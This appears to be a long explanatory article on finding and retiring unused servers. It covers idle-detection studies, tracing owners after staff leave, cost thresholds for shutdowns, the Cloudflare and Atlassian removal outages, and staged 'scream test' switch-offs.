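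### Newer methods

Cloud providers offer their customers fairly simple tools for finding unused machines. According to *CLOUDADV* (2026), those from Microsoft and Amazon apply fixed rules to usage over a set period and give engineers no way to correct them. Google Cloud's *Idle VM recommendations overview* lists several kinds of machines that its free service does not cover, including those with graphics processors, which are often among the most expensive to rent.

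Recent research tries to replace fixed rules with methods that learn from the data. In *Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2024) grouped about 30 days of readings from thousands of virtual machines at a company and treated the group with the lowest activity as inactive. They classed a machine as non-productive if it had stayed in that group for the last seven days. This method classed 35.6 percent of the machines as non-productive, compared with 1.1 percent under ordinary threshold rules.

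The results differ thirtyfold on the same machines, but nobody established which machines were in use. Yang and colleagues consider 35.6 percent reasonable because earlier studies found that over 30 percent of servers were comatose. This is weak support, because the method could have picked the wrong machines even if the total were exactly right. Seven days is also too short to rule out that someone uses a machine once a month.

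The latest study, *Unsupervised Detection of Long-Term Idle Periods in Large-Scale On-Premises Server Fleets* (Javed, Yang and Shahid, 2026), has the same problem. It covers 509 servers and relies on how much each one's activity varies during the day, on the theory that an idle server's activity is steady as well as low. On the 102 servers set aside for testing, the study's method classed 40.7 percent of the days as idle, compared with 8.6 percent for fixed rules and 19.1 and 91.1 percent for two standard statistical methods.

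Javed and colleagues showed that their method flags about five times as much as fixed rules do, though they describe it as about five times more effective. When they added artificial bursts of activity to some idle periods, the method reclassified 98.3 percent of those periods as not idle. This shows that it responds to activity, but not that the quiet servers are unneeded. They acknowledge that it may miss seasonal patterns.

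Yu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Semi-supervised Learning Based Method for Identifying Idle Virtual Machines*, report a precision of 0.946 and a recall of 0.941 for detecting idle machines. But IT staff had labeled the machines by looking at their past resource use, and the test also included 500 artificial examples. The figures therefore measure how well the software imitates people reading usage graphs, who could make the same mistakes as the software.

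Their live trial at the cloud company Sangfor is more informative. The software checked nearly 3,000 virtual machines and gave 133 of them an idle probability above 95 percent. From the published percentages, we can work out what happened to them:

| Outcome | Machines |
|---|---|
| Staff or customers reduced the machine's resources | 83 |
| They shut it down | 3 |
| They reclaimed it | 9 |
| They left it alone for a specific reason | 16 |
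| No confirmation from the user | 22 |

Only 12 of the 133 machines were shut down or reclaimed. The 83 reductions don't show that those machines were unused, because a machine in use can also be larger than it needs to be. Yu and colleagues also list reasons for leaving an idle machine alone. For example, it might be new, hold spare capacity for a sudden increase in demand, or run software whose license depends on the machine's size.

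A failure in the monitoring system can also make busy machines look idle. If a large share of machines, such as 60 percent, lose data at the same time, the researchers' software treats the gap as the result of an upgrade or similar event and ignores it.

Sophisticated methods can also do badly. The tool in *HERO vs. Zombie* (Elinav, Moshinky and colleagues, 2021) combines seven tests, one of which looks for names like "test" or "temp". Elinav and colleagues, who had no access to a live data center, tried it on 33 virtual machines in a laboratory. It found 36 percent of the unused ones, and 45 percent after retraining. Those rates would fit 4 and then 5 out of 11 unused machines, but the paper puts the number at 8.

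### A hundred flagged machines

None of these newer studies improves on the iCSI estimate that roughly one flag in five is wrong. At that rate, if an organization's software flags 100 machines as unused, about 20 of them are in use, but the organization does not know which ones or how many.

The true number of wrong flags could well be lower, because the iCSI study relied on owners' answers. In the Pleco test, owners first called 14 or 15 of the flagged machines productive, but 8 of those turned out to be unused. If owners were mistaken about the same share of the 47 iCSI flags they called wrong, only about 21 of the 225 flags were wrong, or 9 in 100. This estimate is uncertain, because it uses the mistakes of eight owners to correct the answers of 200.

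The share of flags that are wrong could also be much higher where fewer machines are unused. In the iCSI study, 37 percent of the machines were unused, and the tool flagged 64 percent of those and about 10 percent of the machines in use. Suppose it performs equally well at an organization where only 8 percent of machines are unused, as was the case for physical servers at Koomey and Taylor's four sites after their clear-out. Out of 1,000 machines, it would flag about 51 of the 80 unused and 92 of the 920 in use, so about 64 of every 100 flags would be wrong. An organization that has just removed most of its unused machines should therefore trust new flags much less than it trusted the first ones.

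Staff can make fewer wrong flags by requiring stronger evidence, but they will then miss more unused machines, as happened with Pleco's high-confidence flags. How strict they should be depends partly on how much harm a wrong shutdown would do.

Longer measurement will also show that some of the 20 are in use, such as machines that are busy only at the end of the month. It will not help much with standby servers. A standby copy of the payroll system can have the same programs, nightly virus scan and lack of logins as a copy that someone forgot to delete. To tell them apart, staff have to find the person who is relying on the standby copy.

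## Finding who is responsible after people have left

Most inventories have one field for a machine's owner, although several people may qualify. AWS's *OPS02-BP01 Resources have identified owners* advises each organization to define "owner", since an owner might carry the risk, control changes, provide support or pay the bill. AWS also notes that the "Owner" tag, a label that customers attach to a cloud machine, usually names the technical owner, and that a separate tag can name someone on the business side. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a literature review, found that some researchers use "ownership" to mean who wrote a program, though someone else may be responsible for maintaining it.

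Anyone who wants to switch off a server needs to distinguish five roles, shown here for a hypothetical server that produces sales reports.

| Role | Who has it | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the server | A marketing director who has left the company | Why it exists, if anyone can reach the director |
| Runs it | An engineer who installs its patches | Whether it works, but not whether anyone needs it |
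| Pays for it | A finance manager whose budget covers all IT hardware | Roughly what it costs |
| Uses its output | A sales analyst who opens one report each quarter | That the report is useful, but not who else reads it |
| May approve its end | Nobody | – |

The director could have approved the shutdown, but nobody took over that authority when the director left. The server still appears to have an owner because people run it, pay for it and use it. An inventory that listed the engineer as the owner would pass most checks, even though the engineer couldn't say whether to keep the machine.

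The credit bureau Equifax similarly had no designated owner for a far more important system, ACIS, which ran its online dispute portal. In March 2017 Equifax's security staff wrote to an internal mailing list about a serious flaw in widely used web software and asked application owners to patch it within 48 hours. Nobody patched ACIS, and attackers later broke in through it. The company's patching policy defined the roles of application owner and system owner, but when a congressional committee asked Graeme Payne, a former senior vice president, who held those roles for ACIS, he could only guess. Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018) quotes the testimony.

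Payne also testified that the original developers of ACIS were still on staff. Equifax therefore had people who knew the system well, but it had not formally made anyone responsible for it. A named owner might not have prevented the breach, since a security scan missed the flaw too.

### How responsibility gets lost

Ordinary turnover is enough to make most owner records wrong within a few years. Suppose that each year 15 percent of staff leave and another 10 percent change jobs inside the company. Of 100 owners named five years ago, about 44 would still work there (0.85^5 = 0.44), but only about 24 would still be in the same role (0.75^5 = 0.24). About 20 would have other jobs in the company, and 56 would be gone.

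This treats every owner as equally likely to leave. People with a lot invested in a system may be less likely to leave it, which would make 24 percent too low. For unused servers, though, 24 percent is probably too high, because a server often becomes unused when its project ends, which is also when the project's staff move on.

Losses also come in bursts, because several people leave together or because one person who leaves was responsible for a great deal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby and colleagues, 2016) measured this for source code at the telecommunications company Avaya and in Google's Chrome browser. It counted a file as abandoned once people who had left accounted for at least 90 percent of it. At Avaya, turnover left an average of 209 files abandoned per quarter, but the expected number in the worst 5 percent of quarters was 797.

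The Avaya data cover only eight quarters, so the figure of 797 is an extrapolation. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects and found that losses in the worst quarters were between 1.9 and 11.4 times the average. If servers follow the same pattern, one round of layoffs could leave an organization with more ownerless machines than several ordinary years would.

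Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021) and found that an internal transfer can amount to a complete departure, even though the person can still be reached by email. Some former colleagues took two or three weeks to reply, and others had forgotten the system. One group stayed on its project but forgot important details after its client cut the work to eight hours a month. However, Nassif and Robillard cite a study that linked departures from a project to lower software quality but found no significant link for internal moves.

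A reorganization can take away someone's responsibility for a machine even if they stay at the same desk. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook tracks who is responsible for its files, databases and other software assets. It reports about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs, partly because the company was correcting its records.

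Mergers add conflicting records. AWS gives the example of two companies that both use a tag called "CostCenter", one for codes like 5432 and the other for codes like ABC123. If nobody keeps the old company's list of codes after the merger, the tag is still on the server, but people can't use it to find the department.

When a company outsources its IT, the people who know the machines work for another firm, and the company may not learn what it has until the contract ends, as happened at Sun Life. CIO's *Are comatose servers your next big IT headache?* (2015) points out that a business department may also outsource its own work without telling IT, which then has no reason to switch off the old servers.

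### Naming a person or a team

One remedy is to record a team instead of a person. Suppose each member of a five-person team has the same 24 percent chance of still being in the role after five years, and nobody joins. The probability that at least one remains is 1 − 0.76^5, or about 75 percent. New members would raise that figure, and a reorganization that breaks up the team would lower it.

AWS recommends group inboxes so that somebody gets the message when a colleague is on vacation or has left. The company DataChef instead requires a personal work address in its owner tags, because it wants clear accountability. A personal address is no use once its holder leaves, but everyone who reads a group inbox, or a mailing list like the one that received Equifax's request to patch, can assume that someone else will reply.

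It is probably best to record both a team and an individual for each server, so that the team keeps the responsibility and one current member has to answer when asked about it. Facebook uses individual owners and on-call rotations, in which team members take turns responding to problems. Recording a team still helps only if several members know something about the server. The dissertation *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects* found that turnover harms a project less when knowledge is more widely spread.

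### What leaves with the person

An organization can appoint a new owner in a day, but the new owner may not know why the server exists. Developers in Robillard's interviews could often see what a program did but couldn't tell whether its designers had intended it. Similarly, an engineer can see that a server copies a file to another office every Friday, but not whether someone there still needs the file.

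The new owner may not know who or what still uses the server. A program that runs once a year could depend on it, and so could a colleague who has saved its address in a spreadsheet. The trade magazine Mission Critical says that when people leave without documentation, "no one dares to take any action" on their servers for fear of causing an outage.

People who leave may also take with them the knowledge of how to restart the machine. Its programs may have to start in a particular order, or one may need a password that only the previous owner knew. Notes and recordings don't always help. One manager in Robillard's study had taken notes on a program but had never run it alone, and later had to work out what the notes meant. At another company, staff cleaning up a departing employee's files deleted the recordings in which that person had explained the work. If the new owner doubts that a server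 would start again, it is sensible to leave it running.

When people leave, often nobody takes over their work. In five of the eight projects Nassif and Robillard studied, more than half of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for at least two years. Nobody had deleted these files, and no active developer had revised them enough for them to count as recovered. Some of them may have worked well without changes, as some old servers may.

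### Tracing an owner

If the name in the inventory is out of date, staff have to find out some other way who is responsible for the server. They commonly check five sources, but unused servers tend to leave little evidence in any of them.

A login history shows who has used a server, but the latest entries may all come from operations staff who patch every server, or from an administrator account that several people share. Older entries may be gone. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where 90 days of the log recording who created or changed each cloud resource were available. If a project had ended two years earlier, that log would show only the staff who maintain the machine.

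CIO suggests asking the finance department for old invoices, which may list a machine's hardware address, and for the written justification for the purchase. These records can lead to the department that wanted the server. But a virtual machine usually has no invoice of its own, and the money for a physical server may have come from a central IT budget that names no department.

A server's connections to other systems can help identify who is responsible for it. For example, if the server reads from a database, the people who run the database may know who requested access. This works badly when the server exchanges data only with monitoring and backup systems, because those connect to nearly every server.

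The backup team may still have a request from someone who wanted a special backup schedule or the recovery of a lost file. Old copies of the server's disk may also contain documents with people's names on them. But many organizations back up every server by default, so a backup alone is not evidence that anyone asked for it.

The departed person's manager may remember the project or know who inherited it. But managers change roles too. If the manager and the employee each have a 76 percent chance of leaving their role within five years, independently of each other, both will have left in about 58 percent of cases. Reorganizations make this more likely because they often move whole departments. The department's current head may know nothing about the server but may have inherited the authority to decide whether to switch it off, which the engineer who patches it lacks.

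Long-serving colleagues are also worth asking. Rigby and colleagues found that 81 percent of the developers who took over abandoned files at Avaya, and 54 percent of those on Chrome, had at least a year's experience (quoted in Wilson, 2021). If nobody recognizes the server, some organizations switch it off and see who complains.

### Automatic owner assignment

Rigby and colleagues also tried to predict who would take over an abandoned file, using records of who had changed that file and related ones. They correctly predicted who went on to change the file 48 percent of the time at Avaya and 34 percent for Chrome, though that person was not necessarily the best choice. Most servers have no comparable history of changes, so the same approach would have less data to use.

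Facebook built a system called Ownesty to find who is responsible for millions of assets. It collects signs of who works with an asset, such as administrators' actions in a database log, and combines them with information from the asset itself and its current owner record. A model trained on people's past decisions to accept or reject suggested owners then ranks the candidates, typically 3 to 100 of them. Ownesty gives a reason for each suggestion, and a person can accept or reject the suggestion.

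Ahlgren and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but they explain why some assets are hard to assign. The most suitable candidate may have just left, or several people may be equally suitable. They also note that people reject suggestions, delegate them or escalate them to a manager for reasons that are not purely factual. Someone might turn down an old server to avoid the work, and the model could then learn that this person was the wrong owner.

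Commercial tools now also try to identify owners. Datadog's *Ownership Agent* checks six kinds of evidence in order of priority, starting with owner tags. Lower-priority sources include a service catalog, the account that created the resource and patterns in its name. The tool sensibly ignores automation accounts. However, because owner tags come first, a tag that nobody has updated since a reorganization could outrank better evidence.

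Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security ran the most detailed test. Their tool first analyzes how an organization records its work, for instance whether a tag usually leads to a code repository. AI agents then search tickets, code changes, cloud logs and staff directories for people connected to a resource. If an automated process created the resource, the agents look for the person whose code change or ticket triggered that process.

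Gilat and colleagues tried the tool on 100 cloud resources at one organization and compared it with a general-purpose coding agent that had access to the live systems but no special instructions. Together, the two found 230 confirmed links between a person and a resource, of which the tool found 198 (86 percent) and the general agent 130 (57 percent). The researchers prefer a score that gives more weight to people who work directly on a resource. The tool scored 92.1 percent on this measure and the general agent 54.8 percent.

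Almost all of the tool's advantage over the general agent came from resources with no recorded owner. When a person's name was on the resource or a log recorded who had created it, one system found 47 of the 49 people and the other found 48. Without such evidence, the tool found 117 of the 123 people who worked directly on the resource, and the general agent found 47. The tool cost $0.63 per resource, not counting the initial study of the organization.

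These percentages are probably higher than a search through old servers would achieve. Nobody had a complete list of the true owners, so the percentages leave out any owners that both systems missed. An AI model also judged the evidence, although it agreed with the researchers on all 23 borderline cases they labeled by hand. The staff directory listed only 73 people, and the ticket and code records covered about the previous two years. There would be much less evidence for a server from a project that ended five years ago.

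Even if the tool scored perfectly, it would not show who can approve a shutdown, because Gilat and colleagues deliberately make no distinction between people who create, change, run or answer for a resource. For the sales-report server, the tool might well find the engineer and the analyst. But it excludes anyone who has left the organization, so it would miss the marketing director, the only person who ever had the authority to switch the server off.

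## Deciding to switch off a machine nobody can explain

For some flagged machines, even a careful search for owners will find nobody who can say whether to keep them. Someone still has to decide, and leaving a machine on has a cost too. A short calculation shows how sure an organization needs to be before switching one off.

Let p be the probability that somebody needs the machine. Let S be what the organization saves by switching off a machine nobody needs, and L what it loses by switching off one that somebody does. Switching off gains S with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so it pays on average if

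(1 − p) × S > p × L, or equivalently p < S / (S + L).

ENERGY STAR cites an estimate that removing an unused server saves $2,500 a year, or $7,500 over three years. According to Heslin, the estimate comes from Uptime Institute research of around 2009. If switching off a needed machine causes an outage costing $50,000, an assumed figure, removal saves money on average only when the chance that the machine is needed is below 7,500 / 57,500, or 13 percent. In the running example, 20 of the 100 flagged machines are in use, so permanently removing all of them is too risky. It would save $600,000 on the 80 unused machines and lose $1 million on the other 20.

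Now suppose the organization knows no more about the machines, but staff can switch one back on, so a mistake costs only $2,000 in staff time and interrupted work. The limit rises to 7,500 / 9,500, or 79 percent. Switching off all 100 machines still saves $600,000, but the 20 mistakes now cost $40,000.

This works only if people notice the mistakes while staff can still undo them. Any mistake that goes unnoticed until the machine is gone costs the full $50,000. The organization still saves money overall if it catches at least 9 of the 20 mistakes in time.

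The saving is also uncertain, and $2,500 a year is probably too high for many servers. Barclays' clear-out in 2012 saved $800,000 a year on hardware maintenance as well as the $3.4 million on power, a combined saving of about $760 per server removed. Sun Life saved about $270 per server. Neither figure appears to include software licenses, so the true savings were probably somewhat larger.

| Saving per server | Over three years | Limit if a mistake costs $50,000 | Limit if a mistake costs $2,000 |
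|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 a year (Uptime estimate) | $7,500 | 13% | 79% |
| $760 a year (Barclays) | $2,280 | 4% | 53% |
| $270 a year (Sun Life) | $810 | 2% | 29% |

With a 20 percent chance that somebody needs the machine, a reversible shutdown is worthwhile in every row and permanent removal isn't worthwhile in any, so the conclusion for the running example doesn't depend on Uptime's old estimate. The cost of a mistake matters much more, and it varies from machine to machine. Losing a programmer's test server might cost a few hundred dollars, while losing a payroll database on payday could cost far more than $50,000.

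### Why the person approving says no

The person who approves the change ticket for a shutdown stands to gain and lose different amounts than the organization does. Suppose a manager gets credit worth 1 percent of the saving, or $75, while a $50,000 outage would hurt the manager's career as much as losing $10,000 personally. The manager's limit is 75 / 10,075, or 0.7 percent. If a reversible mistake would do the manager only $400 of damage, the limit rises to 16 percent, which is still too low to approve the machines in the running example. A manager who gets no credit has a limit of zero.

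These amounts are invented, but people who have run removal programs describe a similar imbalance. Ken Brill, who founded the Uptime Institute, liked to point out that unplugging servers never earned anyone a promotion. Heslin interprets this to mean that data center staff had no incentive to remove the machines, and that IT executives did not see what idle equipment cost because their departments did not pay the power bill.

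Paul Nally, a director at Barclays, told an Uptime conference in 2013 that flipping the wrong switch causes an outage, and that Barclays had caused one this way. He advised having senior management accept the risk. This makes sense because senior managers answer for the whole budget, so they have a reason to care about the saving as well as the outage. A junior manager acting on their instructions also has less to fear. Nally presented the savings to senior management in dollars rather than kilowatts.

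Barclays also made its shutdowns reversible. Afterwards, "people's reluctance to hit 'approve' sort of abated," Nally says in *EPA urges efficiency but many DCs still far from it* (Thibodeau, 2014). But Barclays was also running a large campaign to make staff aware of costs, and Nally thought people needed "some skin in the game" before they would accept the risk. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from reversibility alone.

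Besides the fear of an outage, the work involved can keep staff from removing a server. Rocco Alonzi, who ran the audit at Sun Life, says that turning off a server can feel overwhelming "even if you are 100% certain that it is no longer required." Staff have to disconnect its power, network and storage, pull it out of the cabinet, destroy the data and dispose of the hardware, while leaving it on takes no work. Under the rule above, a machine that certainly has no users should always be removed, but staff may never get to it if they receive none of the saving.

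Alonzi dealt with this at Sun Life by promising that the data center team would do all the work after the switch-off, which reduced the work for other departments. The team also gave the finance department the details it needed to pass the savings on to the business unit, so the unit had a reason to agree.

Scott Killian, who managed data center services at AOL, called culture the biggest obstacle. Executives were more interested in things like raising revenue, and people would rather move on to "the next great thing" than clean up what they already had. AOL nevertheless removed 8,253 servers in 2012.

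All four agree that managers can know about the waste and still not act on it. But all four promoted or ran removal programs, and three spoke as winners or finalists in Uptime's contest for removing servers, so they had reason to stress how hard the work was. None was a manager who had refused to approve a shutdown. Their accounts cannot show how often blame, extra work or lack of interest keeps a machine running.

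### Owners who hold on to machines

Other flagged machines have an owner who insists on keeping them. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that when the company's IT department asked owners about their servers, the owners typically said they needed them. In some cases, Microsoft attributed this to "asset hoarding".

Teams likely hoard servers partly because replacements take a long time to get. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will want its old server again within three years, and that waiting four days for a new one would cost $4,000 in lost work. Giving up the server then costs the team $400 on average. The organization would save $7,500 by taking the server back, so it should. But the team pays nothing to keep the server, so avoiding the expected $400 loss is reason enough to say it still needs it.

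Some of Microsoft's other findings suggest that teams hoard servers because replacing them is slow, although Microsoft does not name this motive. Setting up a new server in its own data centers took a few days, compared with a few minutes for a virtual machine in its cloud, and some teams had ordered servers too soon. Slow replacement can't be the only reason for hoarding, because virtual machines are quick to replace and about 30 percent of those in Koomey and Taylor's study were comatose. Many of their owners had probably forgotten them, and others may have kept them because they cost nothing to keep.

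Hoarding makes an owner's answer less informative. Suppose that in the running example, the owners of all 20 needed machines and half of the 80 unused ones say "we need it". Owners would then claim 60 machines, only a third of which are needed. The assumed half is close to the share in the Pleco test, where owners at first called 8 of their 18 unused machines productive.

It is more useful to ask what job the machine does, who uses the result and when they last used it than to ask whether anyone needs it. An owner who is hoarding machines can still invent answers, but specific answers are easier to check. Microsoft similarly advises scrutinizing requests for exceptions, but allowing them for machines that are idle for a known reason, such as disaster-recovery servers.

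### Two removals that went wrong

Approvers are right that removing old equipment can cause serious outages, as in well-documented cases at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Atlassian, which makes project management software.

On April 15, 2020, Cloudflare told technicians at one of its two core data centers to remove all the equipment in a cabinet. The servers in it were inactive and held no live data, according to Cloudflare (2020). But the cabinet also contained a patch panel, a board where cables meet, and every connection from that data center to the company's other sites ran through it. A technician unplugged all of those cables within three minutes.

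For four hours and 21 minutes, customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel or change their settings, although the websites Cloudflare served stayed up. Engineers lost time working out which cables to reconnect, because nobody had labeled them clearly. Meanwhile, managers decided every 20 minutes whether to switch to the backup data center. They kept putting it off because they knew from tests that switching back would be complicated.

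Atlassian's outage began on April 5, 2022, when its engineers set out to delete an old app from customers' sites. Atlassian no longer needed the app because it had built the app's features into Jira Service Management, one of its main products. The team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app, and the deletion software accepted either kind of identifier without a warning. A script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes, and some of those customers had no access for up to 14 days (Atlassian, 2022).

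Several checks failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers checked how the script worked but not whether the identifiers were the right kind. A test system could not reveal the error because the identifiers did not exist there. A first run on 30 real sites went well, but its list was made before the misunderstanding. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a normal procedure. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support request, eight minutes after the script started.

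In both cases, staff intended to remove something that was no longer needed. An approver who asked "does anyone still use these servers?" or "does anyone still use this app?" would have received the correct answer and approved the work that caused the outage. Cloudflare's instructions did not mention the cables next to the servers, and Atlassian's script had the wrong target, so more research into whether the servers or the app had users would not have prevented either outage.

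Accidents like these can happen during any removal, so their expected cost reduces the saving from every machine. If one removal in 10,000 caused a $10 million outage, the average cost would be $1,000 per removal. That would still leave most of a $7,500 saving, but removing a server that saves only $810 over three years would no longer be worthwhile.

Nobody knows how often switching off an unexplained server causes an outage. Companies in Uptime's contest removed 30,000 pieces of equipment in its first two years, but Heslin does not report how many outages the removals caused. The Cloudflare and Atlassian outages are famous because they were unusually bad, so a manager cannot use them to estimate how likely a disaster is. Neither company put a cost on its outage in its report.

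They do show that undoing a removal can be hard. Cloudflare's servers and data were intact, but plugging the cables back in still took more than four hours. Atlassian had backups of everything but had only ever restored a few sites at a time. Its first method took about 70 steps and roughly 48 hours per batch, so the recovery would have taken three weeks. Engineers then cut the work to about 30 steps and 12 hours per site by reusing the sites' old identifiers. An organization that assumes a mistake will cost $2,000 should first try reversing a shutdown at the scale it has in mind.

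Atlassian's main remedy was to require a "soft delete", which keeps data recoverable for a set period before the final deletion. It said in an update that by November it had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything. In its review, the company blamed its systems rather than its employees and described its culture as blameless. If staff believe that, they risk less personally by approving a shutdown. But a public letter to customers is weak evidence of how managers treated the people involved.

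### The cost of leaving it on

The calculation so far counts only the running costs of leaving a machine on and ignores the security risk, which can be serious.

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, has sued the telecommunications company Optus over a September 2022 data breach. ACMA alleges in court documents, quoted in TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, that Optus let an internet domain it did not need "sit dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years". A coding error in 2018 had broken the access controls, and the domain became reachable from the internet in 2020. Optus found the error on its main domain but, ACMA alleges, missed it on the dormant one.

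According to Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*, the domain had been dormant since 2017, and Optus decommissioned it only after the attack. ACMA says the breach affected at least 3.6 million active customers. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the case concerns a domain rather than a forgotten server. But if ACMA is right that nobody needed the domain, retiring it in 2017 would have closed this route to the data even though nobody had noticed the coding error.

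Even a small chance of a break-in can change the decision. Suppose an unpatched machine has a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in that causes $200,000 of damage. Over three years, that adds about $6,000 to the benefit of switching it off. The total benefit is then $13,500, which raises the limit for permanent removal from 13 to 21 percent, so the 20 percent risk in the running example would be just acceptable. The added benefit is smaller if staff can patch the machine instead, but they may be as afraid to patch a machine nobody understands as to switch it off.

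Old hardware also fails eventually, so a manager who leaves a needed machine on may only be postponing the outage. Nally warned that if staff leave a server to stagnate for five or six years, "when it eventually dies, we will not be able to recover it." Suppose the machine has a 30 percent chance of failing on its own within three years, and that the failure would also cost $50,000. Switching it off now then adds only $35,000 to the expected loss, and the limit for permanent removal rises from 13 to about 18 percent.

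The later failure could easily be more expensive, because staff can schedule a shutdown for a quiet weekend, while the disk still works and someone who remembers the system may still be around. But some old machines run for years and then fail to restart, so even a trial shutdown can become permanent. For those machines, staff should use the 13 percent limit, not the 79 percent one, unless they can cut the machine off from its users without turning off the power.

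### Experiments on inaction and removal

Even with fair incentives, managers might prefer to leave machines on because people tend to judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

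Someone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept a rate of 9 in 10,000. Most participants gave a number well below that. Their average was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk at all.

The reluctant participants therefore treated a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as one from the flu. If a manager likewise counted the $50,000 outage as $100,000, the limit for permanent removal would fall from 13 to 7 percent. The limit for a reversible shutdown would fall only from 79 to 65 percent, so this bias alone would not stop a manager from approving one.

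Participants were answering a hypothetical question about a child's death, so their answers may not show how people decide about servers. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also question whether the reluctance is about inaction and whether it is a bias. In an organization, a preference for inaction may be rational. If managers are blamed for outages they cause but not for waste they tolerate, they have reason to refuse even without a psychological bias.

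Researchers have also studied whether people think of removing things. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues (2021) gave 1,585 participants eight tasks that they could solve by adding or removing something, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. In one task, 94 people had to make a pattern of squares symmetrical. Seventy-three added squares, 18 removed some and three rearranged them.

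The researchers also offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to stabilize a Lego roof that rested on a single block. Each extra piece cost 10 cents. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar below, but only 40 of 98 people (41 percent) did so. When the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 (61 percent) removed the block.

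Later studies have found that the effect is less general. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, argue that the wording of the original instructions favored adding. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults and 58 children and got mixed results. On neutral patterns, the adults added and removed squares about equally often, and Swedes were more likely than Americans to remove things. In a much larger study, *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) found a general preference for adding, but it was weaker when removing took fewer steps.

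This research probably applies more to the time before anyone flags a server. A team that runs short of capacity may order a new server without considering whether it could reclaim an old one. Once a change ticket proposes a shutdown, the approver can hardly overlook that option. The ticket is a reminder, like the sentence about free removal in the Lego experiment, and many people who read that sentence still did not remove the block.

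The Lego participants also had no boss and could not break anything that someone else relied on. Adams and colleagues can only speculate about why people prefer to add. One possible reason, Adams says in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, is that it is easier to demonstrate a contribution by adding something than by taking it away, which fits Brill's remark about promotions. For example, a manager can show visitors a new system but has nothing to show them after shutting down an old one without an outage.

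### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for leaving a puzzling thing alone comes from *The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and says he may allow it only once the first reformer can explain what the fence is for.

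Somebody went to the trouble of building the fence, so it probably had a purpose, and one person's failure to see that purpose is weak evidence that there isn't one. Likewise, somebody asked for the server, and the engineer who finds it idle may never have worked with the people who use it.

Whether to delay depends on what a search is likely to find and what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a month of asking around would identify the users of 12 of the 20 needed machines in the running example. During that month, the 80 unused machines would cost about $16,700 to run, at $2,500 a year each. If the organization plans to remove the machines permanently, the search would prevent 12 outages that would have cost $600,000 in total. Of the 88 machines still unexplained, 8 would be needed. That share, 9 percent, is below the 13 percent limit, so the organization could then afford to remove them.

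If the shutdown is reversible, the same search prevents only $24,000 of losses. Subtracting the $16,700 in running costs leaves about $7,300 to pay staff for a month of inquiries about 100 machines. Switching the machines off to find their users would probably be cheaper.

A second month of asking is harder to justify if the people who knew what the machine was for have left. Taken literally, Chesterton's condition that nobody should remove a thing until they know why it was put there would then keep the machine running forever. Programmers often get around the same problem by deleting a file that seems unused and checking whether the program still builds and passes its tests. They don't need to know why someone wrote the file if nothing depends on it now. A trial shutdown can similarly test whether a server is still needed, provided that anyone who depends on it would notice during the trial.

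Some machines don't meet that condition, and Chesterton's argument is strongest for them. For example, nobody would notice that the standby payroll server was off until a fire destroyed the main one. Staff should find out what a possible standby is for before they switch it off, even if that takes longer than it would for other machines on the list.

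## Switching off in stages and removing the machine

Once staff have set aside the possible standbys, they can find out whether anyone needs the other flagged machines by disabling them reversibly and waiting for complaints. IT staff call this a scream test. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Staff tell the recorded owner and any recent users when the machine will go off and whom to contact.
2. They make it unavailable for an hour or a day, then bring it back.
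3. They disable it again and leave it off, but keep its disks and settings intact.
4. They wait for weeks or months, ready to restore it if someone complains.
5. They wipe its data and remove it.

The brief interruption is an easy way to identify machines in constant use. If payroll staff can't log in on a Tuesday morning, they will probably call within minutes, and IT can end the test before it does much harm.

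Some firms go straight from notices to removal. In July 2023 InfluxData closed the Sydney and Belgian regions of its cloud service, which stores customers' data. It had sent three emails between February and mid-May, posted a warning on the service's home page and contacted the customers its sales staff dealt with, according to InfluxData's *Discontinuation of AWS ap-southeast-2 (Sydney) and GCP europe-west1 (Belgium)*. Most customers moved their data in time, but some learned of the closure only when the service stopped. InfluxData later recovered the Belgian data, but the Sydney data was permanently lost.

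The company sent the last email seven weeks before the shutdown, and customers could opt out of such emails. In *Message from InfluxData Founder & CTO Paul Dix*, Dix (2023) wrote that the company should have stopped the service for an hour or a day and then restored it, so that anyone who had missed the notices could save their data. He also wrote that it should have tried harder to reach customers who were still reading and writing data as usual in the last weeks.

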